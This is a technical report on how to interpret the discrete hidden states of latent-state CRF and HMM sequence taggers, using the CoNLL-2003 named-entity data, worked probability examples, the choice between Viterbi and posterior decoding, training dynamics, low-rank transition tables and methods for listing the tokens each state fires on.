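# Reading the Meanings of Discrete Hidden States in Sequence-Labelling Models

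## Sequence labelling models and their hidden states

Sequence labelling is the task of assigning a category to every unit of a sequence, such as a part of speech to each word of a sentence or a gesture to each frame of a video. The units are called tokens, which in this report are usually words, and the categories are called labels. A tagger is a program that learns to do this task from sequences that people have already labelled.

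Some taggers assign each token to one of a set of numbered hidden states, often several hundred, and use that state to determine the label. Nobody defines these states, and they don't appear in the training data, so researchers interpret a state by listing the tokens assigned to it and looking for what those tokens share. Thai, Murty and colleagues (2017), in *Low-Rank Hidden State Embeddings for Viterbi Sequence Labeling*, did this for a tagger trained on news text and found, among others, one state for surnames and another for name particles such as "van". How much researchers can conclude from such a list depends on how the model arrives at its states.

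### Labelling names in news text

The task in that case was named-entity recognition, which means finding the phrases in a text that name something and sorting them by type. The data set, CoNLL-2003, came from a competition held in 2003 by the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. According to *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003), the English part consists of Reuters news stories, with training stories from the end of August 1996 and test stories from December 1996. The training set has 14,987 sentences and 203,621 tokens, in which annotators at the University of Antwerp marked 7,140 locations, 6,600 persons, 6,321 organisations and 3,438 "miscellaneous" names. The miscellaneous type includes adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the "1000 Lakes Rally".

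The task's official web page, CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, has a short sentence with its labels:

| Token | U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | I-ORG | O | I-PER | O | O | I-LOC | O |

The scheme is the IOB encoding. A token outside every name gets O, and a token inside a name gets I- followed by the type. That leaves one ambiguity, since two names of the same type in direct succession would look like one long name. In that situation, and only there, the first token of the second name gets a B- label. Such cases do occur. Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, take one from the CoNLL-2003 data, "Australian Davis Cup captain John Newcombe", where "Australian" and "Davis Cup" are separate miscellaneous names:

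| Token | Australian | Davis | Cup | captain | John | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | I-MISC | B-MISC | I-MISC | O | I-PER | I-PER |

Four types with an I- and a B- label each, plus O, would make nine labels. Thai and colleagues used eight, saying only that B-PER "is not needed". The likely reason is that a comma or another word always separates one person name from the next in the data.

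The encoding affects how hidden states can be interpreted. "John" and "Newcombe" carry the same label, so the training labels don't distinguish a first name from a surname, or the start of a name from its end. Under the alternative BIO encoding, every name opens with a B- label, so a state that marks the beginnings of names might only reproduce that label. Under IOB, such a state has learned a distinction that the annotators' labels mostly omit.

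Taggers are scored on whole names, so a name counts as correct only if the tagger gets its type and both its ends right. Marking only "Newcombe" in "John Newcombe" gets no credit. Precision is the share of the names the tagger finds that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text that it finds correctly. The usual summary figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

### Hidden Markov models and conditional random fields

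The oldest of the models in question is the hidden Markov model, or HMM. It describes a sequence as the visible product of a chain of states that an observer cannot see. Stamp (2004), in *A Revealing Introduction to Hidden Markov Models*, explains it with past climates. Suppose each year was either hot (H) or cold (C), long before thermometers, and all that remains is the width of the tree rings: small, medium or large. A hot year follows a hot year with probability 0.7, and a cold year follows a cold one with probability 0.6. The first year is hot with probability 0.6. Rings depend on the year's temperature:

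| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot year | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cold year | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These numbers are the whole model. Each state depends only on the state before it, and each observation only on the current state. For a state sequence $z$ and observations $x$ of length $T$, the joint probability is therefore a product:

$$p(z, x) = \big[p(z_1)\, p(x_1 \mid z_1)\big] \times \big[p(z_2 \mid z_1)\, p(x_2 \mid z_2)\big] \times \cdots \times \big[p(z_T \mid z_{T-1})\, p(x_T \mid z_T)\big]$$

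where $p(z_1)$ is the probability of the first state. Suppose the rings over four years were small, medium, small, large. For the first two of those years, the sequence CH has probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0448. The factors are the chances of a cold first year, of a small ring in a cold year, of a hot year after a cold one, and of a medium ring in a hot year. Longer sequences add two more factors for each further year.

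In the simplest use of an HMM for tagging, the states are the labels themselves and the observations are the words. The training data include the labels, so the states are hidden only when the model tags new text. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, note that this approach is weak for names, because the only feature of each word the model uses is its identity, and many names in new text never occurred in training. Capital letters, word endings and neighbouring words could help, but an HMM would have to model how the states generate all of these features, which depend on one another in complicated ways.

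A conditional random field (CRF) avoids the difficulty by modelling only the probability of the labels given the words, not the words themselves. The linear-chain CRF, the version for sequences, adds up scores for how well each label suits its token and transition scores for how well each label suits the one before it.

$$E(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \psi_{xy}(x_t, y_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \psi_{yy}(y_t, y_{t+1})$$

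$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp E(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \exp E(y' \mid x)}$$

The denominator sums over every possible label sequence $y'$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Sutton and McCallum show that the label probabilities of any HMM are also those of some linear-chain CRF, which uses the logarithms of the HMM's probabilities as its scores. A CRF's scores, however, need not be logarithms of probabilities. Adding 5 to every transition score changes none of the probabilities, because all label sequences for a sentence have the same number of transitions, so a transition score is meaningful only relative to the others.

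HMMs and CRFs also differ in how their states can be read. An HMM has a table for each state listing the observations it produces, like the two rows of ring widths above. A CRF has no such table, so one has to run it on text to learn which words go with a state.

In neural taggers the token scores come from an encoder, a neural network that turns the input into a vector of features for each token. A strong encoder makes the chain less necessary. Lignos and Kamyab describe how, by 2020, encoders captured enough context that a fairly good tagger could drop the CRF and pick the best label for each token separately. This is much faster, but such taggers more often produce label sequences that break the rules of the encoding. Thai and colleagues deliberately made their encoder weak. It receives only the letters and identity of the current word, so any information their tagger uses from the surrounding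 sentence has to pass through the chain.

### Several hidden states for each label

With eight labels, a linear chain can carry very little from one token to the next. After "John" it can pass on that the last token was inside a person name, but not that it was a first name. The remedy is to run the chain over a larger set of hidden states, several for each label. The result is a latent-state CRF. Writing $f_t$ for the feature vector of token $t$ and $z_t$ for its hidden state, Thai and colleagues score a label sequence and a state sequence together:

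$$E(y, z \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, \psi_{zf}(f_t, z_t) + \psi_{zy}(z_t, y_t) \,\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \psi_{zz}(z_t, z_{t+1})$$

The first term scores the state against the input, the second scores the label against the state, and the third is the transition score, now between states. A sequence of states is a path. Since the training data contain labels but no states, the probability of a label sequence has to take in every path that could lie behind it:

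$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{z} \exp E(y, z \mid x)$$

where $Z$ is the same sum taken over all label sequences as well.

In the 2017 tagger, the middle term, the state-to-label score, is fixed rather than learned. Before training, the designers give each label a separate block of states. The score is 0 if the state belongs to the label's block and minus infinity if it does not. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a path that leaves the blocks of a label sequence contributes nothing to that sequence's probability. Each path therefore belongs to exactly one label sequence. Sun (2014) notes in *Exact Decoding on Latent Variable Conditional Models is NP-Hard* that an ordinary CRF is the special case with one state in each block.

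The largest model of 2017 had 512 states, or 64 for each of the eight labels if the blocks are equal. The state numbers in the paper fit that arrangement. The states with lists of first names, surnames and name particles are numbers 204, 228 and 192. All three fall between 192 and 255, which would be the fourth block of 64 if the states are numbered from zero.

The model's construction therefore determines part of what a token list shows. However the model is trained, a state from the I-PER block fires only on tokens that the tagger labels I-PER, so a list full of people's names under such a state is expected if the tagger is accurate. Only the way tokens divide among the states within a block could reveal something new.

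In *Hidden-state Conditional Random Fields*, Quattoni, Wang and colleagues added hidden states to a CRF that assigns one label to a whole input, such as a picture of a car or a complete arm gesture. The states were meant to capture the parts of the object or the phases of the gesture, and in their multi-class gesture model all classes shared the same twelve states. They also examined what some states represented, and found that in car images the model sometimes assigned a patch to a state more by its position than by its appearance. In *Latent-Dynamic Discriminative Models for Continuous Gesture Recognition*, Morency, Quattoni and Darrell (2007) instead labelled each video frame and gave each label a separate set of states. The 2017 tagger builds directly on this latent-dynamic CRF, keeping its structure but compressing the table of transition scores into a low-rank form so that the number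 of states can grow into the hundreds.

In a follow-up, *Embedded-State Latent Conditional Random Fields for Sequence Labeling*, Thai, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) gave more states to the more frequent kinds of name instead of giving every label an equal block. They report that the allocation "greatly influences the performance of the model". A model's designers therefore limit how finely it can divide up a label's tokens when they choose how many states to give that label.

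### Best path and state posterior

A sentence of seven tokens has $512^7$ possible paths through 512 states, about nine billion billion. No program can add them up one at a time. But the scores link only neighbouring states, so a program can work through the sentence from left to right and keep one running total for each state. This is the forward algorithm. The total for state $j$ at token $t$ collects all the partial paths that end there:

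$$\alpha_t(j) = e^{\psi_{zf}(f_t,\, j)} \sum_{i} \alpha_{t-1}(i)\; e^{\psi_{zz}(i,\, j)}$$

The first token has no predecessor, so its total is $e^{\psi_{zf}(f_1, j)}$. The totals at the last token sum to $Z$. For the seven-token sentence, this procedure multiplies a total by a transition fewer than two million times. Running the same procedure with only the states in the blocks of a given label sequence gives the numerator of that sequence's probability.

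A backward pass does the same from the right-hand end, starting from $\beta_T(i) = 1$:

$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_{j} e^{\psi_{zz}(i,\, j)}\; e^{\psi_{zf}(f_{t+1},\, j)}\; \beta_{t+1}(j)$$

Multiplying the two passes and dividing by $Z$ gives the state posterior, the probability that token $t$ is in state $j$ when all paths count:

$$P(z_t = j \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_t(j)\, \beta_t(j)}{Z}$$

The Viterbi algorithm is the forward algorithm with the sum replaced by a maximum:

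$$\delta_t(j) = e^{\psi_{zf}(f_t,\, j)} \max_{i} \; \delta_{t-1}(i)\; e^{\psi_{zz}(i,\, j)}$$

For each state, the program keeps only the best way to reach it and records the previous state. At the end, the program takes the state with the highest score and follows these records back to the start. This gives the best path, which is the sequence of states with the highest score. A state fires on a token when the best path assigns the token to that state.

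Both procedures can be used to decide which state a token is in, but their results can differ. Stamp's example of four years of tree rings is small enough to check by hand. The same recursions apply, with the HMM's probabilities in place of the exponentials and the first-state probabilities included at the start. The first year's ring is small, which gives values of 0.06 for hot (0.6 × 0.1) and 0.28 for cold (0.4 × 0.7). The second year's ring is medium, which is more likely in a hot year than in a cold one. The best path ending in a hot second year is CH, at 0.0448, and the best ending in a cold one is CC, at 0.0336. If the record stopped here, Viterbi would return CH.

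The third ring is small again, which strongly suggests a cold year, and a cold year is twice as likely after a cold year as after a hot one (0.6 against 0.3). The path CCC has a probability of 0.0141 and CHC has 0.0094, so the second year in the best path changes from hot to cold. The last ring is large, so the best path ends with a hot year and is CCCH.

The posterior for the second year gives a different result, slightly favouring hot over cold. For a hot second year, the forward total is 0.0616 and the backward total is 0.0812, with a product of about 0.0050. For a cold one, the totals are 0.0372 and 0.1244, with a product of about 0.0046.

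| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | small | medium | small | large |
| Probability of hot | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Most probable state | C | H | C | H |
| Best path | C | C | C | H |

Both rows are correct. CCCH is the most probable of the sixteen sequences given the rings, but its probability is only 29 per cent. The other fifteen sequences share the remaining 71 per cent, and enough of them have a hot second year to make "hot" slightly more probable than "cold" for that year alone. A list of the years assigned to "cold" on the best path would include year two without showing this near-tie. With 64 states per block instead of two states in all, there are more ways for near-ties to occur, and a list made from the best path would hide those too.

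A tagger ought to output the most probable label sequence, but the best path through the hidden states may belong to a different one. Choosing the best path puts a label at a disadvantage if its probability is spread over several states rather than concentrated in one. For example, suppose a sentence has one token and two possible labels, each with two states. The first label's states have probabilities 0.30 and 0.30, and the second's have 0.38 and 0.02. The best path goes through the state with 0.38 and so yields the second label, although the first is more probable, by 0.60 to 0.40.

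For a single token, the remedy is to add up the probabilities of the states in each label's block. Sun proved that finding the most probable label sequence for a whole sentence is NP-hard even when every label has its own block of states, so a method that is fast on every input is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a standard hard problem, finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a network, into a labelling problem. In Sun's example with four nodes, the resulting model has eighteen possible paths, each with probability 1/18. Three of these paths produce the most probable label sequence, but looking for the most probable path doesn't help find it because all the paths are equally probable.

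That is a worst case. Sun observed that trained models usually put most of their probability on a few top-ranked paths, and built a search on this. It goes through the paths from most to least probable, computes the total probability of each label sequence it meets, and stops once no other sequence can be more probable than the best one found. Thai and colleagues do not use such a search. They state in their 2018 paper that Viterbi looks for the best configuration of the hidden states rather than of the labels, and that the labels then follow from the states. The 2017 abstract refers to "exact Viterbi inference over output labels", but the paper uses the same procedure of replacing sums with maxima, which is exact only for paths.

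This shortcut is useful for interpreting the states because the tagger reads each token's label from the state that fires on it. A list of firings therefore records a step the tagger actually takes to produce its output. Training, however, uses the sum over all paths and never selects the best one.

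## How training gives hidden states different jobs

Training a latent-state CRF raises the probability of the correct label sequences step by step. At each step, the program calculates whether slightly increasing each score in the model would make the correct labels more or less probable, and adjusts the score accordingly. This procedure does not refer to surnames. If one state in the I-PER block comes to fire on surnames and another on name particles, either that division made the correct labels more probable or it is left over from the scores' random starting values.

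Petrov and Klein, in *Discriminative Log-Linear Grammars with Latent Variables*, give the gradient for grammars with hidden states, which they describe as CRFs over trees. For a chain it takes the same form. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times a path goes from state $i$ to state $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial \psi_{zz}(i,j)} = \mathbb{E}[\,n_{ij} \mid x, y\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,n_{ij} \mid x\,]$$

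The first expectation is over the paths that fit the correct labels, and the second is over all paths. Training therefore raises a transition's score when the transition is more common among paths that fit the correct labels than among all paths.

### Why identical states stay identical

If two states in one block start with the same scores for every token and the same transition scores in and out, exchanging them in a path leaves the path's score unchanged. Their expected counts are therefore equal, and so are their gradients. The two states remain identical after every update, so they function as a single state however long training lasts.

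HMMs have the same problem. Standard training computes the state posteriors for every observation, uses them as fractional counts to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeats. If every probability starts uniform, each year in the record of four tree rings (small, medium, small, large) counts as half hot and half cold. The first round then gives both states the same table, 0.5 for small rings and 0.25 each for medium and large, which are the shares of each ring size in the record. The transition probabilities stay at 0.5, and later rounds change nothing. Stamp therefore insists on random starting values that are close to uniform but not exactly uniform.

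Very little randomness is enough to give hidden states different jobs. Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, split each grammar symbol into two copies and added 1% noise to make the copies differ. Matsuzaki, Miyao and Tsujii (2005), in *Probabilistic CFG with latent annotations*, multiplied each starting probability by a random factor. The noise also determines which copy gets which job, so a state's number within its block is arbitrary, and another training run may divide the label differently.

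A sentence of one token shows how a small difference grows. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and let $r_j$ be state $j$'s share of that probability. The posterior of state $j$ is $r_j$ among paths with the correct label and $r_j P$ among all paths, so the gradient for its token score is

$$r_j - r_j P = r_j\,(1 - P)$$

If $P$ is 0.6 and two states have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, their gradients are 0.28 and 0.12. The state that suits the token better moves further towards it, and has a larger share the next time a similar token comes up. The other state may have the larger share for other tokens, and it moves further towards those.

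Because of the factor $1 - P$, the gradient almost vanishes once the tagger is nearly certain of a token's label, so training does little to divide that label's tokens any further. Separate states for men's and women's first names, for example, would arise only by chance or because the distinction helps predict labels somewhere.

### A second state as an extra detector

One way for an additional state to help is by recognising a different kind of token. For a single token, the score of a label is the log-sum-exp of the scores of its states:

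$$s(y) = \log \sum_{j \in B(y)} \exp \psi_{zf}(f, j)$$

where $B(y)$ is the label's block. This quantity is never below the highest score in the block, and never above it by more than the logarithm of the number of states. The label therefore scores well if any one of its states does.

Suppose the encoder reduces each token to a number $f$ for its length. Organisation names contain very short tokens such as "UN" ($f = -3$) and very long ones such as "Telecommunications" ($f = 3$), while ordinary words lie in between ($f = 0$). The state scores in the 2017 tagger are linear in the features. With one state, the organisation label's score at 0 is the average of its scores at −3 and 3, so it cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. With two states, scoring $2f - 3$ and $-2f - 3$, the label scores about 3 at either end and −2.3 in the middle, so it beats a rival label with a constant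 score of 0 at the ends but not in the middle.

Some states in the 2017 tagger look like detectors of this kind. Thai and colleagues list one that fires on "British" and "German", one on "Korean-related" and "Beijing-funded", and one on numbers such as "911". All three states have indices in what would be the I-MISC block, and their tokens have little in common in spelling. This evidence is only suggestive, because the encoder is a neural network and could learn features that bring such different tokens together, which would make separate detectors unnecessary.

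In an HMM over words, a second state cannot be a detector, and extra states can help only through the order in which they follow one another. For a single word, two states give a weighted average of their two tables of word probabilities, and one state could have that average as its own table. *Low-Rank Constraints for Fast Inference in Structured Models* (Chiu, Deng and Rush, 2022) makes this point and contrasts these models with HMMs whose observations are continuous and follow bell curves, where a mixture of several curves can take shapes that one curve cannot.

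### A second state as memory

Each state has its own transition scores, so the state chosen at one token can affect the state chosen at the next. With a single state for I-PER, the score for moving from I-PER to I-PER is the same after "van", where the name nearly always continues, and after "Miller", where it usually ends.

Suppose a model labels each token in two text fragments as either I-PER or O. In the first fragment, "van" comes before an unfamiliar surname, and in the second, "Miller" comes before an unfamiliar word that is not part of the name. The encoder scores each token on its own and cannot distinguish the two unfamiliar words, so it scores both 0 for I-PER and 1 for O. It scores both "van" and "Miller" 2 for I-PER and 0 for O.

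Now divide I-PER into a particle state and a surname state. "Van" scores 2 as a particle and −3 as a surname, and "Miller" the reverse. The unfamiliar words score −3 as particles and 0 as surnames. The transition from particle to surname scores 3, the one from particle to O scores −3, and all others score 0. Summing over all paths gives the probability that the unfamiliar word belongs to a person name:

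| Model | After "van" | After "Miller" |
|---|---|---|
| One I-PER state, I-PER to I-PER scores 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One I-PER state, I-PER to I-PER scores 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Particle and surname states | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Raising the one-state model's single transition score improves its prediction after "van" but worsens it after "Miller". Whatever the score, the model gives the next word the same probability $p$ of being in a name in both cases, so the probabilities of the two correct labels multiply to $p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 0.25. With two states, the product is 0.97 × 0.70, or 0.68. The gain in likelihood comes entirely from the transitions, since the unfamiliar word's own scores favour O throughout.

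Thai and colleagues report that the state for name particles in the 2017 tagger almost always leads to a surname state, and that this improves accuracy when the surname is only weakly associated with the person label. They don't give a separate score for such names.

Hidden states can also carry information across many tokens. In a sentence that begins "Boston's Mo Vaughn went 3-for-3 with a walk", "Boston" means the baseball team. The hidden-state model labelled it an organisation, while the model without hidden states labelled it a location. Most of the words that reveal the sport are outside any name, so their label is O. If O has many states, the transitions between them can carry the fact that this is a baseball report from one word to the next, which a single O state can't do. The information can travel in either direction because the probability of a path depends on the whole sentence.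 In "Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits", a special state for "the" kept the last two words inside the organisation's name. Thai and colleagues picked out both examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it matters.

Better evidence comes from a part-of-speech tagger for Chinese. In *Improving A Simple Bigram HMM Part-of-Speech Tagger by Latent Annotation*, Huang, Eidelman and Harper (2009) started with an HMM in which each tag depends only on the previous tag, and split the tags into hidden states. In their example, "Mr. Smith", both words are proper nouns but could have different states. The plain HMM tagged 92.25% of the test words correctly. An HMM that looked back two tags reached 93.99%, and the HMM with hidden states reached 94.53% while still looking back only one step. These states produce words from tables, so they cannot have helped as detectors.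 The improvement must come from memory, apart from any contribution from Huang and colleagues' special treatment of rare words, which was needed because the word tables began to overfit as the number of states grew.

### How many states, and how many transition scores

The number of transition scores grows with the square of the number of states. With 512 states, there are 262,144 scores, more than the number of tokens in the CoNLL-2003 training set. Many pairs of states rarely occur together, so their scores can fit noise in the data.

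To reduce the number, Thai and colleagues give each state two short vectors, $u_i$ for its behaviour as a predecessor and $v_j$ for its behaviour as a successor. The transition score is their product:

$$\psi_{zz}(i,j) = u_i \cdot v_j = (UV^\top)_{ij}$$

With vectors of length 16, the matrices $U$ and $V$ together have 2 × 512 × 16 = 16,384 entries. The table they produce has rank at most 16, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. States with similar vectors have similar transitions, so what the model learns about a common state carries over to a rare one like it.

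Chiu and colleagues use a small HMM to show that many states with a low-rank table are not equivalent to fewer states. Its transition probabilities are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is one third of the middle row plus two thirds of the bottom row, so the rank is two. If each state always produces its own symbol, no HMM with two states gives the same probabilities for pairs of symbols.

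The 2017 paper compares a full table with a low-rank one. The scores are F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set:

| Hidden states | Full table | Low-rank table | Lead of low rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.88 | – | – |
| 16 | 83.69 | 84.03 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 84.31 | 84.58 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 84.52 | 85.02 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 84.36 | 86.29 | 1.93 |
| 256 | 84.82 | 86.83 | 2.01 |
| 512 | 84.78 | 86.91 | 2.13 |

With 8 states, one for each label, the model is an ordinary linear-chain CRF. The full table gains 2.4 points by 32 states and then almost stops improving. The low-rank table keeps improving and ends 5 points above the 8-state score. It leads the full table by only about 0.3 points at 16 and 32 states, where its two vectors per state take as many numbers as the full table. From 128 states on, where it uses far fewer numbers, it leads by about 2 points, as we would expect if the full table was overfitting.

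Because the encoder saw one token at a time, these gains show how much hidden states can contribute when nothing else supplies context.

The low-rank table does not save time in this model, because the forward algorithm needs the exponentials of the transition scores, and the exponential of $u_i \cdot v_j$ does not split into a factor for $i$ and a factor for $j$. Chiu and colleagues call the lack of a faster algorithm in the 2018 model "a missed opportunity", but a faster algorithm required a different model. They built one that imposes the low rank on the transition probabilities themselves. The forward sums then factor, and training with 16,384 states ran more than three times as fast. Their constraint rules out a table in which every state is followed only by itself, whereas a low-rank table of log scores can come close to that pattern if the vectors are long enough. Low rank does not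 speed up the search for the best path in either model, because the maximum cannot be moved inside the sum.

Chiu and colleagues tested their HMMs on predicting the next word of news text. Limiting the rank of the transition table slightly hurt the smaller models and made little difference above about 4,000 states, provided the rank was at least an eighth of the number of states. Even without this limit, the transition table of an HMM with 16,384 states had an effective rank of only 9,187 after training.

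More states tend to help at this task, with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020), predictions kept improving up to 65,536 states, though by less at each step, and were still worse than those of recurrent networks. *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) reports the same tendency for low-rank HMMs. More recent results suggest that the encoder matters more than the chain. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), adding neural components improved HMMs of every size. But an HMM with 16,384 states and a compressed table did not do significantly better than one with 1,024 states and a full table, which needed a similar amount of computation.

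### Hidden states behind a recurrent encoder

In their 2018 follow-up, Thai and colleagues computed the hidden-state scores from the output of a much stronger encoder, a recurrent network that reads the whole text in both directions. They tested the model on finding fields such as author, title and venue in 2,476 bibliographic citations, and on finding items such as medicines and appointments in 101 records of nurses handing over patients at the end of a shift. For the nursing records, they trained 101 models, each with a different record held out, and scored the combined output.

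| Data | Ordinary CRF | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 95.07 | 95.18 |
| Nursing records | 68.66 | 70.32 |

The improvement was five points in 2017, but only 0.11 on the citations and 1.66 on the nursing records. The encoder is a likely reason, since a recurrent encoder can carry much of the context that only the states could carry before. It may not be the only reason, because the tasks also differ from the one in 2017. Neogi and Dauwels (2019), in *Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields for Single and Multi-label Sequence Modeling*, avoided standard language data sets for a related reason. They argue that results on those data sets depend mostly on the quality of the input features and vary little between models.

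A second table in the 2018 paper varies the rank:

| Data | Rank 10 | Rank 20 | Rank 30 | Rank 40 | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 94.92 | 95.18 | 94.91 | 94.88 | 95.13 |
| Nursing records | 70.06 | 71.51 | 69.92 | 70.33 | 71.11 |

Thai and colleagues chose rank 20 as the best setting for both data sets, but their score for the nursing records is 70.32 in the main comparison and 71.51 in the table by rank. They do not explain the difference, which is nearly as large as the reported gain over the ordinary CRF.

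The case for low rank is also much weaker here than in 2017. The full table scores within 0.4 points of the best low-rank setting on the nursing records and within 0.05 on the citations, and it beats ranks 10, 30 and 40 on both. Those three ranks also score below the ordinary CRF on the citations. Every setting beats it on the nursing records, so the hidden states themselves probably helped there.

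The nursing records also contain labelling rules that depend on what came earlier. The annotators marked only the first word that reveals a patient's sex, so a later "she" gets no such label. A chain over labels keeps no record of the first occurrence once an O follows it. With several states for O, the model can use some before the first occurrence and others after it. Among common items, F1 improved most for medicines, from 55.28 to 71.10, and Thai and colleagues attribute this to the rule that a medicine and its dosage occur together. Some of the other large gains are weak evidence of improvement. For example, the largest gain on the citations, from 66.67 to 100, is for a field that occurs only once in the test set.

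These scores are out of date as measures of how well software can label text, but they are still useful for comparing models that differ in little besides their hidden states.

### Dividing the states among the labels

Thai and colleagues chose the frequency-based allocation of hidden states in their 2018 model after trying several rules, including one based on counts of the individual IOB labels. They publish no scores for the alternatives.

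A label's frequency is a crude guide to how many hidden states it needs. Petrov and colleagues point to the comma, whose part-of-speech tag is very common but nearly always stands for the same character, so splitting it only leaves less data for each state. They used the training data to set the number of states, splitting every symbol and then merging back the splits that contributed least to the likelihood. After six rounds, proper nouns had 62 states, determiners had 17 and the comma had one. Huang and colleagues used a similar procedure for Chinese and found that nouns and verbs were split heavily but interjections very little. When designers fix the number in advance, a label may have more states than useful distinctions, and the surplus states may divide its tokens in ways that don't affect the output.

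Another option is to replace the single chain of hidden states with two or more parallel chains that influence each other, as Neogi and Dauwels do. With eight labels and eight states per label in each of two chains, every label has 64 combinations of states, as many as in the largest tagger of 2017, but each chain's table has only 4,096 entries. Further small tables link the chains. Each token then has two hidden states, so a list of tokens for either state would show only part of what the model has assigned to each token.

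### Splitting states step by step

Training can create all the states at once or build them up by repeated splitting. Petrov and colleagues compared the two methods on parsing, the task of finding the phrase structure of sentences. They started with a grammar of ordinary symbols, such as those for noun phrases and determiners. In each round they split every symbol in two, added 1% noise, and continued training. For comparison, they trained grammars of the same size with all the states present from the start.

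With two states per symbol, splitting in stages is identical to training all the states at once, and both reached an F1 of 76.1 for phrases. With four states, splitting in stages scored 83.7 against 83.2, and with sixteen it scored 88.4 against 87.3. Training can only improve step by step from its current position, so it can settle on a poor arrangement when it handles many states at once. When the states are split in stages, there is only one new distinction to find within each existing state in each round.

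Staged splitting also leaves a record of the order in which distinctions appeared. Before any split, the determiner symbol's most probable words were "the" (0.50), "a" (0.24) and "The" (0.08). The next two rounds divided it as follows:

| After one split | Kind of word after two splits | Most probable words after two splits |
|---|---|---|
| that 0.15, this 0.14, some 0.11 | demonstratives | this 0.39, that 0.28, That 0.11 |
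| | words of quantity | some 0.20, all 0.19, those 0.12 |
| the 0.54, a 0.25, The 0.09 | definite article | the 0.80, The 0.15, a 0.01 |
| | indefinite article | a 0.61, the 0.19, an 0.10 |

The first split separated "the" and "a" from words such as "this" and "some". The second divided both groups, separating the definite article from the indefinite and demonstratives from words of quantity. A third separated "the" (0.96) from "The" (0.93), which mostly distinguishes the middle of a sentence from its beginning. The grammar produces words from tables, so these divisions help only because the words occur in different contexts.

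Petrov and Klein later trained such grammars the way a CRF is trained, to maximise the probability of the correct tree given the sentence, and the same four kinds of determiner emerged. This suggests that the division reflects the language more than the training method, although Petrov and Klein warn that inspecting learned structures after the fact "is prone to seeing what one expects".

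## Listing the tokens each state fires on

Researchers can guard against seeing what they expect by deciding how to make a list before reading it. To make one, a researcher runs the trained model on a text, records a state for every token, counts how often each word goes with each state, ranks the words, and prints the top of each ranking with its context. Every step involves a choice that can change which words rank highest. The lists that Thai and colleagues published in 2017 give three to eight words per state, without counts, contexts or a selection rule, so a reader can't tell how much they depend on such choices.

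An HMM makes part of this work unnecessary, because sorting a state's emission table (its observation probabilities) gives a list at once. A neural HMM can have such a table too. In *Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models*, Tran, Bisk and colleagues (2016) built an HMM whose probabilities come from networks, and each of its states still has a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

A latent-state CRF has no emission table, and its token scores can't be used as one. Every path passes through exactly one state at each token, so adding 5 to the scores of all 512 states for "Miller" changes no probability. A higher score for "Miller" than for "Jensen" in some state therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the state favors "Miller". Researchers have to estimate the table by counting how often each state occurs with each token in a text, and the estimates change with the text.

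### Choosing a text and recording the states

Held-out text, which is not used in training, is the better default. Training text supplies the most firings, but training has fitted the model's scores to those sentences, so a division of names that fits them by accident can look as clean there as one that carries over to new text. Held-out text also contains words that never occurred in the training sentences, and a state that fires on new surnames can't be just a memorised list of names from training.

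Using held-out text leaves fewer examples per state. The 6,600 person names in the CoNLL-2003 training set average about 103 per state in a model with 64 states. A held-out text a quarter as long, with names equally frequent, would have about 26 per state. Training text is still the right choice when the aim is to describe that text. Tran and colleagues trained and evaluated their model on the same newspaper corpus because the task was to sort its words into 45 classes without any labels.

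Even two texts from the same source can give different lists. The CoNLL-2003 training and test stories are some months apart, so different people were in the news. A surname state could have different top words in each, even though the model is the same.

If several trained models are available, one should be chosen before anyone looks at the lists. Chandak, Lee and Stamp (2021), in *A Comparison of Word2Vec, HMM2Vec, and PCA2Vec for Malware Classification*, recommend training several HMMs from different starting values and keeping the one that gives the data the highest probability. Choosing the model with the most readable states instead would favour the expected result.

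The next choice is whether to identify firings by the best path or by the state posterior. The best path gives each firing a definite place in the text, but it hides near-ties. If two states in a block have posteriors of 0.51 and 0.49 on each of a hundred one-word sentences, the best path counts 100 firings for the first state and none for the second, while the posteriors add up to 51 and 49. On the best path, the second state would look unused, although it is nearly a duplicate of the first. A sensible compromise is to list firings on the best path and record the chosen state's posterior next to each one.

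The tagger should predict the labels itself during this run, even if the correct ones are available. Forcing the correct labels would keep every mislabelled token out of the state's list, and these errors can help show what the state responds to.

### Counting words and occurrences

A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs. If a state fires ninety times on "Clinton" and once each on ten other surnames, it fires a hundred times but on only eleven types. Counting occurrences shows what the state mostly fires on in this text, while the number of types indicates how widely it applies.

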